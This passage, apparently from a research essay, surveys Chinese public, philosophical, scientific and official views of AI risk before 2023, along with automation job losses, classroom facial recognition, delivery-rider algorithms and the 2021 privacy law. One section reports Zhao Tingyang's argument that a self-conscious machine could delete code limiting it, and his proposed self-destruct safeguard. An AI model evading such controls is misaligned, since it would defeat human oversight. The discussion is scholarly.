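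State media covered the subject. The day after the speech, the state broadcaster's English service, CGTN, published *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017). The state newspaper *China Daily* followed with Ma (2017), *Hawking highlights huge risks from AI*, which opens with the conflict between an astronaut and the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Both reports were in English, so many of their readers were probably foreigners. For domestic readers, the conference's organisers published the whole speech in English and Chinese on their WeChat account, and the popular-science outlet Zhishifenzi republished it. The games channel of a general web portal also republished it, under the title *GMIC北京2017霍金教授演讲* ("Professor Hawking's Speech at GMIC Beijing 2017"), and people who had never looked for an article on AI ethics could have come across it there.

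Hawking also answered eight questions from executives, scientists, investors and Weibo users, none of which were about superintelligence or loss of control. The investor Kai-Fu Lee came closest. He noted that Hawking often spoke of restraining AI, said that restraining people was harder, and asked what to do about internet companies that profited from their users' data. Others asked whether the soul was a quantum phenomenon, what to tell aliens about human civilisation and which books to read. Only the musician and investor Hu Haiquan mentioned extinction, asking whether some disaster other than an asteroid might wipe out humanity. In reply, Hawking mentioned overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and water shortages, but not AI.

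Eight questions that the organisers may have selected cannot measure public interest. But Lee clearly turned from the control of AI to privacy, which is how crowding out would work on a small scale. Hawking, by contrast, brought up control when a Weibo user asked what would drive the next great revolution. He answered computer science, and added that humans must make sure they control AI and not the other way round.

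A public discussion held by *Wenhui Bao* in the summer of 2017 covered both China's place in the AI race and the possible end of humans. According to the newspaper's report of 18 July, the speakers discussed whether China was leading or following in the worldwide contest over AI. The AI researcher Wei Hui put China slightly behind the United States and far ahead of other countries, though short of original work. The next day's report describes how Liu Dingyi, an engineer in the audience, asked about the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim, made in Beijing earlier that month, that organic humans would gradually come to an end. Yu Hai replied that machines had intelligence but no consciousness. He could not predict whether engineers would one day be able to give them a mind like a human's, but he trusted future generations not to let their own creation destroy them.

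Technology executives were often less interested in extinction and loss of control. At the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan, 19 guests, most of them company leaders, met in March 2017 to discuss the world of 2045. The Boao Forum for Asia's *2045 请回答* (2017) ("2045, Please Answer") lists as one of their main conclusions that AI was unlikely to acquire self-awareness or emotions. Jack Ma, co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba, was similarly dismissive when he debated Elon Musk in Shanghai in 2019.

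### Philosophers

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went much further than the journalists. In a long essay published in 2018, he treated superintelligence as an existential risk and proposed conditions that humans should meet before they build it. He separated this danger from AI's near-term problems. The researcher Jeffrey Ding translated the essay, and his summary, *The Bostrom of China?*, lists four near-term worries: the decisions of self-driving cars, unemployment, people's alienation from each other, and AI weapons.

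One condition was an almost unlimited supply of energy, so that humans and machines would not compete for resources. Another was a self-destruct device that would go off if the system tried to change its own program. Zhao also called for a new kind of world politics based on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea that he had developed into a theory of world order. He thought that only a political system covering the whole world could restrain the states and companies that would otherwise take such risks, as Zhou explains in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review of Zhao's short 2022 book on AI.

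The self-destruct device follows from Zhao's argument in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (2019) that the danger would come from a machine's self-consciousness, not its capacity. A program that plays Go better than any human still follows the rules it was given, but a machine that could reflect on its own system could replace those rules, so Zhao wanted to stop it at that moment. He doubted that engineers could make such a machine safe by building in human ethics, because it could delete any code that limited its freedom. The same objection seems to apply to the self-destruct device, unless its designers could put it permanently out of the machine's reach.

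Despite Ding's title, Zhao also differs from Bostrom in his focus on consciousness. Bostrom's argument requires only that a machine pursue a goal very capably, whether or not it is conscious. Someone who agreed with Zhao could therefore take extinction seriously in principle but see no danger in any system that existed at the time.

A professor of political philosophy told Ding that Zhao was very influential in China, and Zhao's 2019 article was on its journal's list of most-cited papers. Other philosophers raised the danger only to argue against despair. Han Shuifa of Peking University began *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", 2019) by acknowledging that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even eliminate humans. He then defended optimism on the ground that people improve their own intelligence as they build and improve AI. He presented this as a reply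 to popular opinion, which he described as pessimistic and helpless about where AI was heading. He cited no survey for that in his summary of the argument, but he evidently did not think the fear was new to readers.

Yuan's *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("Artificial Intelligence: To Rule or to Serve Humans?") approached the question through Marxist philosophy. Yuan argued that the risks of AI come from its applications, which depend on how a society organises production, so the danger is a bad economic system rather than the machine. Bing Song, who edited a collection of Chinese philosophers' essays on AI, wrote in Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that many of these philosophers worried that people would lose their autonomy, their free will and eventually their sense of purpose. Junhua Zhu's review of academic journals likewise found that threats to human agency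 were prominent but covered much more than extinction. Song added that little of this discussion had reached Western-language media, which may be one reason foreigners assumed it did not exist.

### Scientists

Among computer scientists, Huang Tiejun of Peking University was one of the first to write about superintelligence. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes his 2015 article on a "superbrain" that would match or surpass the human brain. Huang saw no fundamental obstacle to building one, and expected people to know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans. Such machines could run without rest, work together in any number and repeatedly improve themselves.

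Huang drew a hopeful conclusion from the same abilities that lead other writers to fear superintelligence. He thought a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than people and would let humanity escape its physical limits by merging into a grander evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". A researcher coding the article's tone would probably count it as positive, although Huang was discussing the end of humanity in its present form.

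Six years later Huang co-wrote the paper on artificial general intelligence with Liu, Zhang and four others. They treated the subject as a technical problem and identified three sources of risk: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that humans cannot control. They proposed studying how such systems work, aligning them with human values and keeping them under control, and standardising how developers build and train them.

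*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes this as one of the earliest substantial discussions of artificial general intelligence by Chinese researchers, but a confused one. The team called evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by trial and selection, a feasible way to give a machine human values, but wrote in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult and that only a simulation of the whole brain could do it. If this was among the best Chinese technical work on the subject in 2021, few Chinese scientists can have been studying the subject seriously, even though senior ones were willing to put their names to such work.

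Scientists' remarks about losing control sometimes also concerned ordinary systems. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of AI research in China, told a conference in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of robots only when they became about as intelligent as humans. He thought humans had already lost control of machines with only rudimentary intelligence. He was talking about the difficulty of controlling neural networks, and he stressed the dangers of biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. He called these problems an immediate worry rather than a long-term one. Zhang was also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gave him a commercial reason to emphasise them.

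### What people said when asked

The survey by Zeng and Sun is the most direct evidence of what a larger group of Chinese people thought before ChatGPT. They collected 1,049 questionnaires and discarded 17 as invalid, leaving 1,032. The survey was anonymous and had 13 questions, any of which respondents could skip.

More than half of the respondents worked in science or AI. AI scholars made up 14.15% of the sample, developers of AI technology 14.73%, and people in other natural sciences 27.33%. Another 5.33% were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and 38.47% had other professions. The sample included 63 people with fellowships or similar honours from Chinese AI and computing organisations, which had helped to invite them. Huang Tiejun took part in the early discussions about the survey and helped to contact these organisations.

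| Answer | All respondents | Respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Humans are willing to live in harmony with strong AI | 68.51% | 75.81% |
| Strong AI can live in harmony with humans | 68.99% | 69.35% |

The last two figures for all respondents may be the wrong way round, because Zeng and Sun swap them elsewhere in their report, but the difference is too small to matter. The figures for people with honours depend on very few individuals. The 72.13% who saw an existential risk were 44 out of 61, and with two or three fewer, the share would have fallen to that of the whole sample.

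About 706 respondents saw an existential risk and about 796 wanted strong AI. That is 1,502 yes answers from 1,032 people, so at least 470 of them, or 45.5%, thought that strong AI endangered humanity's existence and should be developed anyway. They may have considered the risk small, or believed that scientists would solve the problem in time. Zeng and Sun did not ask how likely extinction was, so a person who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 90% could both have answered yes.

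Support for development was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 63.64%, or 35 of about 55 people. People outside AI were more likely than those in the field to see an existential risk, so the large number of AI professionals probably lowered the 68.41% figure, if it had any effect. Voluntary participation could have raised the figure, because people who already found strong AI exciting or frightening had more reason to open the questionnaire. The wording of the question could also have raised it, because the question named the risk and respondents only had to agree.

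The open answers partly avoid this last problem. Zeng and Sun asked what risks strong AI posed and let people reply in their own words. The most common worry was that humans would be unable to control it, and some respondents wrote that it might destroy humanity. Others feared that machines would enslave, rule or replace people. Unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor were also prominent. Privacy and rivalry with the United States do not appear in the summary of the answers.

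This result is weaker evidence against the common claim than it might seem. The survey asked about strong AI, which it defined to include superintelligence, and people who have just read that definition are likely to think of lost control. If asked about AI in general, they might have put jobs first. Zeng and Sun also give no counts for the open answers. They write that uncontrollability was the most frequent worry, but also that "most" participants were concerned about unemployment and inequality, so uncontrollability may have led by only a small margin.

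### Believing in a risk and bringing it up

The survey results appeared only in March 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, so they could not have influenced public discussion in 2021. The survey also does not show how often the respondents raised the subject themselves.

Many people can believe that AI poses an existential risk even if few posts mention it. Suppose 1,000 people each write 20 posts about AI in a year, and 684 of them believe in the risk. If the believers mention it in one of every 200 posts, they will produce about 68 posts on the subject out of 20,000, or 0.34%. A topic model would almost certainly miss them. A researcher who counted posts would conclude that hardly anyone cared about extinction, even though a survey would show that two thirds of the same people believed in the danger.

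The opposite error is also possible, because people who reject an idea write about it too. Wang's rebuttal of Urban's essay and the Boao guests' conclusion about self-awareness would both count as talk about the dangers of advanced AI. A rise in mentions could come from growing fear or from growing irritation with that fear.

People who believed in the risk may have said little about it because they thought it was far off. Most respondents did not expect strong AI within ten years, and the date they chose most often was 2050. Only three of the 62 people with honours who answered a question about 2030 thought that AI could reach human level by then. A danger expected in thirty years gives people little to report now, whereas they can write about a factory replacing its workers with robots as soon as it happens.

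## Job loss: a public worry that officials did not yet share

By 2015, factories in southern China were replacing workers with robots, and local governments were paying them to do it. Dongguan, a manufacturing city in the Pearl River Delta, ran a programme called "Replacing Humans with Robots" from 2014 to 2016 and set aside 200 million yuan a year to help firms upgrade. *Can Robots Save Dongguan?*, from HKUST IEMS in Hong Kong, criticised the plan for treating labour as a cost without assessing longer-term effects on workers, such as unemployment and loss of skills.

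People outside government often worried openly about job loss from AI, while officials tended to stress the benefits. Officials did know about the risk. The State Council listed employment among the challenges of AI in 2017 and wrote in 2021 that AI was continuing to replace workers. But before 2023, officials do not seem to have considered the problem urgent.

### From "workerless factories" to "robots create jobs"

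*Robot Threat or Robot Dividend?*, an article in Made in China Journal by Huang Yu, describes how Chinese media coverage of automation changed. Huang began fieldwork in the delta's factories in late 2015. That year, official media celebrated a "workerless factory" in Dongguan run by a phone-parts maker that had received a city subsidy. The company claimed that one robot could replace up to eight workers. In 2016, news spread that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn had cut 60,000 jobs at its Kunshan factory, more than half the total.

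Most reporters approved, because manufacturers had complained for years that they could not find enough workers. Xing Lijian was more critical in *Beijing Youth Daily*, arguing that when migrant workers left, local governments saved money on schools, health care and housing and did not have to retrain anyone.

Huang writes that as journalists began to warn of mass unemployment, coverage turned to the jobs that robots would create. Reporters cited the "Luddite fallacy", the supposedly mistaken belief that new machines raise overall unemployment. They also quoted the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, which put the gain at 3.6 jobs per robot. Coverage became even more positive after the State Council published its AI plan in July 2017.

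Huang's own evidence from Dongguan was less reassuring. The four firms with figures from before and after automation had cut their production-line workforces by between 67% and 85%. By early 2017 the city's subsidy scheme had eliminated 190,000 jobs, far more than the estimated shortage of 100,000 workers in 2015. Nationally, however, robots were still rare, with 68 for every 10,000 employees in 2016. Foxconn could not use its robots widely on the assembly line because they broke down so often.

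A factory owner named Shen gave a different picture in DigiChina's *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China’s Push for Automation*, published by a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. If a machine let him do with five people what had taken ten, he gave the other five something else to do, perhaps on a new production line. Simple arithmetic connects his experience with Huang's:

number of workers = output × workers needed per unit of output

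If a machine halves the number of workers needed per unit, employment stays the same only if output doubles. Shen was short of staff and could expand, but a company with no new orders would dismiss five people.

Many factory workers were apparently not afraid of losing their jobs to robots. Stanford King Center's *Robot Inc* reports a study by economists in China and the United States, who found that workers saw robots as positive and that companies were not using them to replace current employees. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in Shanghai, describes workers who thought machines would always need operators. Yet *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024), which followed Chinese households over time, found that robots did harm workers. A one-standard-deviation increase in a worker's exposure to robots, roughly the typical difference from the average,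 lowered employment by 7% and hourly earnings by 8%.

These findings may be compatible, because a factory that automates can keep its current workers and stop hiring, or win orders from a competitor that then dismisses people. In either case, workers in the automated factory would have little reason to worry. So the job fears of educated people on Zhihu did not simply reflect what was happening on factory floors.

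### Forecasts that half of all jobs would go

Much of the public argument was about larger changes still to come. Kai-Fu Lee, the investor who had asked Hawking about internet companies and data, had 50 million Weibo followers, according to the South China Morning Post's *A jobless future is coming, says China tech guru Kai-Fu Lee*. In a 2017 book, he and his co-author Wang predicted that AI would soon replace about half of the jobs people then held, those requiring "less than five seconds of thinking". According to *Shaping a smart world* (Xing, 2017), Lee said higher unemployment was inevitable, but the book also predicted that at least half of people should find new jobs working with machines. *China Daily* published Xing's article two weeks before the State Council released its AI plan, so a state newspaper was willing to print such a forecast, at least in English.

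Lee's predictions varied. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying in 2017 that AI would probably replace 50% of human jobs, create great wealth and wipe out poverty. In an essay, he wrote that AI and robots would soon be able to do half of people's job *tasks* better and at almost no cost. This second forecast is much weaker, because an accountant who hands half her tasks to a program can keep her job if her employer finds her enough other work.

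Lee's *Tech Companies Should Stop Pretending A.I. Won't Destroy Jobs* is gloomier than most Chinese press coverage. He recalled telling an American taxi driver that self-driving vehicles would take his job in 15 to 20 years, and wrote that a driver in China would have about ten. He acknowledged that earlier technologies had created new jobs, as Chinese reporters were arguing, but thought it dangerous to assume that this would happen again. He accepted that doctors and lawyers might work better alongside AI, but not that most people would. He also rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, because money would not restore people's dignity or their sense of being useful. He proposed finding the jobs AI could not do and training people for them.

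Consultancies gave even larger numbers. *Is China Ready for Intelligent Automation?*, from the American think tank CSIS, cites a McKinsey estimate that activities open to automation occupied the equivalent of 395 million full-time workers in China, compared with 61 million in the United States. The estimate measures working time, not how many people would lose their jobs. Two people who each spend half their time on such activities count as one full-time worker, and both might keep their jobs.

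The same table shows why employers might not automate everything they could. McKinsey put the yearly wages for this work at $3.6 trillion in China, or about $9,100 per worker, and $2.3 trillion in the United States, or about $37,700 per worker. A machine that replaced one full-time worker would therefore save an American employer about four times as much as a Chinese one.

### Progress for society and loss for individuals

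Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that Zhihu users who wrote about work often weighed harm to individuals or particular groups against the "progress of society". Several looked forward to people's "liberation" from tedious labour, which would leave more time for creative work or leisure. Others worried that machines would make people idle.

In 2020 one user accepted that AI benefited humanity as a whole but denied that it would benefit every individual. The user argued that automation would concentrate wealth in fewer and fewer hands, and that higher productivity did not mean higher real incomes for people who lost their jobs. Economic growth alone does not resolve this objection, because it can leave some workers poorer.

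In 2019, one user drew on Marxist theory to argue that full automation would undermine capitalism. Machines would eliminate human labour, and capitalists would lose their customers because people would have no wages to spend. Capitalists would therefore insist on keeping AI at a level "not too high or too low".

The weak point in this argument is that no single capitalist has much reason to keep workers whom machines could replace. Suppose 100 identical firms each pay 100 yuan in wages, and workers spend all of it on the firms' products. A firm that replaces its workers saves 100 yuan. Total sales fall by 100 yuan, but the loss is spread over all 100 firms, so this one loses only 1 yuan. If all 100 firms do the same, each saves 100 yuan, loses 100 yuan in sales, and still has to pay for its machines. The firms would need a government or a cartel to enforce a limit on replacing workers. The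 example leaves out exports, welfare payments and spending by the owners, all of which could keep sales up.

The same user thought things would go better without capitalists. Everyone would own the means of production, wage labour would end, and people would work because they wanted to. An elected body could manage production, or AI could run it directly. The user offered direct AI control as part of the solution, though a writer concerned about loss of control would see it as a danger.

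The advice on Zhihu was usually more modest. One user recommended continuous learning and a little programming, and quoted the ancient strategist Sun Tzu on knowing yourself and your enemy. Another thought AI would gradually take over teachers' repetitive work but could never replace teachers, because education requires human contact.

Huang's visit to a robotics course in Dongguan in 2016 suggests that retraining would not have helped most assembly-line workers. The basic course cost 6,000 yuan and the advanced one 15,800 yuan. Most of the students already knew electrical work or machine maintenance, and one had left a 7,000-yuan-a-month job to attend. Only one of the eight manufacturers Huang studied invested in training its workers. When Huang presented early findings to some workers at the end of 2015, they asked why the city subsidised firms and not the people who had lost their jobs.

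### What officials wrote about jobs

The State Council's 2017 plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), lists changes in employment first among the problems that AI may cause, before violations of privacy. Under the plan, officials were to focus on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The plan also calls for research on how AI would change jobs, for lifelong learning, and for retraining people in simple and repetitive work. These are short passages in a long plan to build an AI industry, but they show that the leadership had identified the problem.

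Later that year the industry ministry published a three-year plan for AI. According to China Policy's *next generation AI development plan released*, experts believed the benefits would outweigh unemployment and other disruption. Huang found a similar answer in the media, that technology would create more jobs than it destroyed.

In August 2021 the State Council went further in its employment plan for 2021 to 2025, which said that businesses were adopting AI faster and that the technology's job-replacing effect "continues to appear". It ordered officials to track this effect, prevent it from being concentrated in a short period, help people move between industries and train workers in AI skills. But the plan also encouraged firms to replace people with machines in dangerous work and to automate simple, repetitive jobs. AI took up one clause in a list of employment problems that also included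 discrimination, weak protection for gig workers and an unstable international situation.

The State Council had described both a threat and an opportunity, but the official *Science and Technology Daily* led with the opportunity when it introduced the plan to its English readers in September, and they could easily have come away with a more cheerful impression. *Sci-tech Sparks High-quality Employment Opportunities* (Li, 2021) began with new openings for workers and entrepreneurs and the target of 55 million new urban jobs by 2025.

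Officials were also more willing to retrain people than to redistribute income. Chinese researchers were debating a tax on robots by 2019, according to *How Chinese make sense of the AI future*, a 2026 article in the American newsletter ChinaTalk. But Xi Jinping warned against "welfarism" in a 2021 speech and said generous benefits encouraged idleness. A government with that view had a reason to recommend retraining, which would cost less than supporting everyone who lost a job.

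### How little policy specialists worried

The best-known evidence that officials were calm dates from after 2022. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan describes asking roughly 12 influential Chinese AI policy specialists to rank a list of risks by how much they worried about each over the next ten years. Jobs ranked sixth out of seven in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of everything else. The list also included catastrophic risk, but Sheehan does not give its rank.

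Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific. The participants were not a random sample, and they may not have revealed their real views. In a group of 12, one person ranking job loss first instead of last would change its average rank by half a place. The rise from sixth to second therefore probably required several people to rank it higher, but if different people took part in 2026, some of the rise could reflect the change in participants.

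A low rank in 2024 is also weak evidence about 2021. ChatGPT had since given these specialists new reasons to worry about misinformation and extreme risks, which may have pushed jobs down the ranking even if their concern about jobs had not changed. The ranking fits the official documents if officials saw job loss as a real problem that could wait.

Sheehan attributes part of the later change to a dispute in Wuhan, where Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service in 2024. In late June, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Most of the letter was about ordinary ride-hailing apps, but social media users seized on the passages about robots. A couple of weeks later, a Baidu taxi hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument about livelihoods became one of the most popular topics online.

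One person told Sheehan that drivers had also gone on a kind of strike, ordering driverless taxis and cancelling them at the last minute until the system stopped working. He could find no record of this, and thought it might be a rumour or that censors might have deleted the evidence. Several influential policy specialists told him independently that the dispute had changed official thinking. He admits that the effect seems out of proportion to the dispute, and points out that young people were struggling to find work and many employees were facing pay cuts. The dispute in Wuhan may therefore have drawn officials' attention to a worry that the weak economy had already created.

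State media had not always been sympathetic. According to ChinaTalk, the state news agency Xinhua once compared people who feared self-driving cars to the machine-breakers of early industrial England, before the official tone softened. This supports Sheehan's account of a change in attitude, although he may exaggerate how new the official concern was. He says the government's 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy contains some of its most direct language yet on jobs, but the 2021 employment plan was at least as direct.

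### Two lessons from the 1990s

Sheehan attributes the earlier calm to economic growth. Output per person in China grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and senior officials had typically spent their adult lives watching better jobs replace old ones. Sheehan guesses that officials expected the same from AI, and that many ordinary people felt similarly.

An essay in the American magazine Asterisk draws a darker lesson from the same decades. More than 24 million people had lost jobs in the state sector by the end of 1999, many of them in the industrial north-east. In Tiexi, a district of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. State employers had also provided housing, medical care and pensions, so people lost much more than their wages. The government opened re-employment centres that offered training and allowances, but the allowances were often too small or never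 arrived. Many people concluded that no one could stop such a change and that anyone who failed to adapt would be left behind, which the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls a "last bus" mentality.

On this account, optimism and fear can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who expects AI to bring a better job and someone who is terrified of losing their current one may both sign up for a programming course and tell a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Either feeling could have motivated the Zhihu users who recommended constant learning. Mao and Shi-Kupfer connected the users' advice with Sun Tzu and Daoist ideas about change, and the layoffs are a more recent possible explanation.

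A survey could partly separate the two accounts by asking people whether they expect AI to help the country and whether they expect it to help them personally. If memories of the layoffs matter, people in the north-east should be more pessimistic on the second question than people in the Pearl River Delta, which grew rapidly in the 1990s. Officials' calm before 2023 fits Sheehan's account well, since officials had benefited from the reforms. It is less certain that ordinary people were calm for the same reason.

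### Jobs and extinction in the same discussions

Fear of unemployment does not seem to have displaced fear of extinction. The surviving examples suggest that discussion of both grew between 2015 and 2017, sometimes because of the same event. AlphaGo led some people to ask whether machines would defeat humanity, while Lee's essay used it as evidence that AI would soon outperform telemarketers, receptionists and truck drivers. Hawking mentioned lost jobs and lost control in the same speech, and people in the 2021 survey mentioned both when they described the risks of strong AI in their own words.

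Mao and Shi-Kupfer's data could provide a more direct test, but they did not report how often jobs and humanity appeared together. The Zhihu sample would be too small to show much anyway. If 12% of the 372 answers mentioned jobs, 10% mentioned humanity and the two concerns were unrelated, about four or five answers would mention both, but chance could easily produce two or eight. Their limit of three reasons per text would also hide some overlap, since an answer about jobs, inequality and human autonomy could not also be counted under humanity.

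The best case for displacement comes from Lee's 2017 book, in which he and Wang forecast huge job losses but also included a chapter on what AI could not possibly achieve, which covered imagination, emotions and self-consciousness. Readers who accepted both would have expected machines to take their jobs but seen little reason to fear that machines would turn against them. But Lee saw unemployment as more than an economic problem. In his 2018 book he called it the "real AI crisis", more important than who won the race between China and the United States. IEEE Spectrum quotes his prediction that workers who lost their jobs would have to ask what it means to be human.

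A later essay shows how closely the subjects can be connected. *怎样看待AI就业冲击?* ("How Should We View AI's Impact on Employment?"), a Chinese text translated by CSIS, warns that artificial general intelligence would spare no job and calls it a "terminator" of almost all professions. In 2015 *Wenhui Bao* had used the same word to ask whether AI would end humanity. A researcher who counted "terminator" as a sign of existential risk would misclassify the later essay, which is about jobs. But filing it under employment would miss that it is about machines able to do everything humans can.

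## Privacy, facial recognition and platform algorithms

Complaints about privacy and platform algorithms usually concerned something that had already happened, whereas warnings about job loss were mostly forecasts. Critics could point to victims, such as exhausted pupils and injured delivery riders, and name a company to blame. Three disputes between 2019 and 2021 began with public exposure and ended with an official response.

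### Cameras in the classroom

In early September 2019, a photo spread online showing software from the Beijing company Megvii analysing teenage students' behaviour in class. The software recorded how often they raised their hands and estimated from face and body movements how often they paid attention. *AI Startup Megvii Gets Knuckles Rapped over Class Monitoring Demo* (Zhao 2019) describes the criticism on Weibo, some of which the popular-science outlet Zhishifenzi reposted. Megvii replied that the photo showed a product demonstration and that its school products were meant for campus safety, and it switched off comments under the reply.

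In April, an investigation in Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) had already quoted a student who said the camera could read the characters in her notebook. Another said nobody dared to yawn because the system gave each student a public score, and that the whole class slept at their desks during breaks.

The argument soon turned to China Pharmaceutical University in Nanjing. Yicai Global's *Chinese Ministry Recommends Caution After Facial Recognition Enters Classrooms* reported that the university was testing Megvii equipment in two classrooms. A university official said that the cameras did not infringe privacy because classrooms were public places, and that the university had consulted the police. China Daily's *Classroom cams raise debate at university* also quotes a student who welcomed cameras in dormitories to prevent theft, but not in lessons.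 A China Daily commentary rejected the university's argument and called the monitoring unacceptable. In Legal Daily, experts warned that constant monitoring offended students' dignity and could teach them to perform for the camera.

On 5 September Lei Chaozi, head of the education ministry's science and technology department, said the government would "curb and regulate" facial recognition in schools. The China Project's *China to curb facial recognition technology in schools* reports that he cited the Nanjing case and told schools not to collect data they did not need. A Hangzhou high school had installed similar cameras in 2018. The BBC's *China to curb facial recognition and apps in schools* reports that the ministry also wanted schools to consult parents, students and teachers before introducing new technology, and to register their apps by the end of the year.

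Public anger seems to have prompted Lei's remarks, but not the whole policy. The guidance on education apps from the ministry and seven other departments is dated 15 August, before the photo spread. The ministry had also helped to create the problem. South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence is watching China's students* points out that universities had installed face scanners as part of the ministry's "smart campuses" campaign. Global Voices' *China* (2022) describes AI cameras still in many classrooms three years later, and parents who considered them a necessary evil.

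### A law professor and a safari park

Guo Bing, an associate professor of law, bought an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park in April 2019. He paid 1,360 yuan and entered with his fingerprint, according to CGTN's *Chinese court finds for plaintiff in first facial recognition lawsuit* (2020). In October the park texted him that visitors now had to use facial recognition. He asked for a refund and sued when the park refused. VICE's *Facial Recognition Is Running Amok in China* says he wanted to draw attention to the technology's dangers. The government was backing facial-recognition companies at the time, but Hong Kong Free Press (2020) reports that Chinese media covered the suit as the first of its kind in the country.

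Guo won in November 2020 and again on appeal the following April. Ma (2021), in *Court upholds ruling in facial recognition case*, reports that the park had to pay him 1,038 yuan for breach of contract. State media told people that they could now "bravely say no to facial recognition". Shen (2021), in *China's first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end with new ruling*, was more cautious, noting that the court had not examined whether the park could keep turning away visitors who withheld their facial data. Guo had bought his pass before the park changed its entry system, so someone who bought one afterwards could not have made the same argument.

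### Delivery riders and their deadlines

On 8 September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", based on six months of reporting. It examined the software that the food delivery companies Meituan and Ele.me used to assign orders and set deadlines. Chuang (2020), a collective that writes about labour in China, translated the article into English.

When a customer places an order, Meituan's system looks for a nearby rider with a direct route. It usually gives each rider a batch of three to five orders. Five orders mean ten tasks, because the rider has to collect and deliver each meal. A Meituan station manager told *Renwu* that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018.

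Delivery riders who missed a deadline could lose pay, so many sped, ran red lights or rode against traffic. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called this an "inverse algorithm". Because the platforms used riders' data to refine their systems, riders who broke the law to arrive on time may have made even shorter delivery times look achievable. In Shanghai, traffic police recorded a rider killed or injured roughly every two days in the first half of 2017. One rider, whom *Renwu* calls Zhu Dahe, crashed while avoiding a bicycle, and his first thought was that he would be late. He paid 80 yuan for the spilled meal, about 12 times the delivery fee.

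Both companies responded the next day. The South China Morning Post's *Meituan, Ele.me relax food delivery time targets after backlash* reports that Meituan gave riders eight more minutes so that they could wait for lifts and slow down at crossroads. Ele.me announced a button that let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer. In Yicai Global's *Labor Conditions Expose Prompts Ele.me to Let Clients Forgive Late Food Deliveries*, a Shanghai consumer-protection official objected that this made customers bear the delay. Pandaily's *Chinese Food Delivery Platforms Embroiled in Controversy* reports that about 380,000 people answered a Zhihu poll on whether five more minutes would solve the riders' difficulties, and 69% said no. The poll is rare evidence of how many people an argument about algorithms could reach.

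State television joined the criticism. The presenter Bai Yansong said that platforms should treat riders as people rather than machines, and the broadcaster's finance channel called for some oversight. *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) describes the regulation that followed. In July 2021, seven government bodies told platforms to use a "moderate" algorithm with looser time limits instead of the "strictest algorithm". A month later, the internet regulator's draft rules on recommendation algorithms included a provision on software that assigns work. Meituan and Ele.me then had to file descriptions of their algorithms with the regulator. Meituan wrote that it showed customers the longest of four estimated delivery times.

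Journalists, academics and riders had thus helped shape a national regulation. But *Renwu* published its article just as the government was turning against the large technology companies, and Sheehan and Du think it might have been too inflammatory a few years earlier. Riders also had less freedom than the people who wrote about them. Police detained those who tried to organise strikes, and The Nation's *China's Delivery Drivers Rage Against the Algorithm* adds that censors act quickly on news of such protests.

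### The 2021 privacy law

China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, and the law took effect that November. Under the law (DigiChina's translation, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021), a company needs a person's consent or another legal ground, such as a contract, to use personal data. It cannot refuse service to someone who withholds consent unless it needs the data to provide the service. This rule largely answers the question the court left open in Guo's case, because the park had relied on his fingerprint for months. For grave violations, regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual revenue.

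The law also applies to state bodies, which may handle only the data that their legal duties require. But they do not need consent to do so, and they can skip notifying people if notice would interfere with those duties. A state body that breaks the rules can be ordered to correct the problem, and the officials responsible can be sanctioned, but the law does not provide for fines like those companies face. A visitor can therefore refuse a face scan at the park gate and still expect to get in, but a passer-by has no right to refuse a police camera in the street outside. The law requires only that public cameras serve public security and have clear signs.

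Even these limits were likely to be hard to enforce against the state. In DigiChina's *How will China's Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021), written while the law was still a draft, Jamie Horsley called its application to all state bodies largely aspirational. Chinese courts were reluctant to judge national security matters, and legal challenges to government agencies rarely succeeded.

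Jia (2024) argues in *Authoritarian Privacy* that the law helped the leadership preserve state surveillance. By protecting citizens from criminals, greedy companies and careless local governments, the central leadership could present itself as the guardian of privacy and soften criticism of its own intrusions. According to Jia, the leadership also wanted a larger digital economy and better national security. Officials could also be criticised, as when a national legislative office declared local rules unlawful because they let traffic police search drivers' phones.

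### Twenty-three investigations on WeChat

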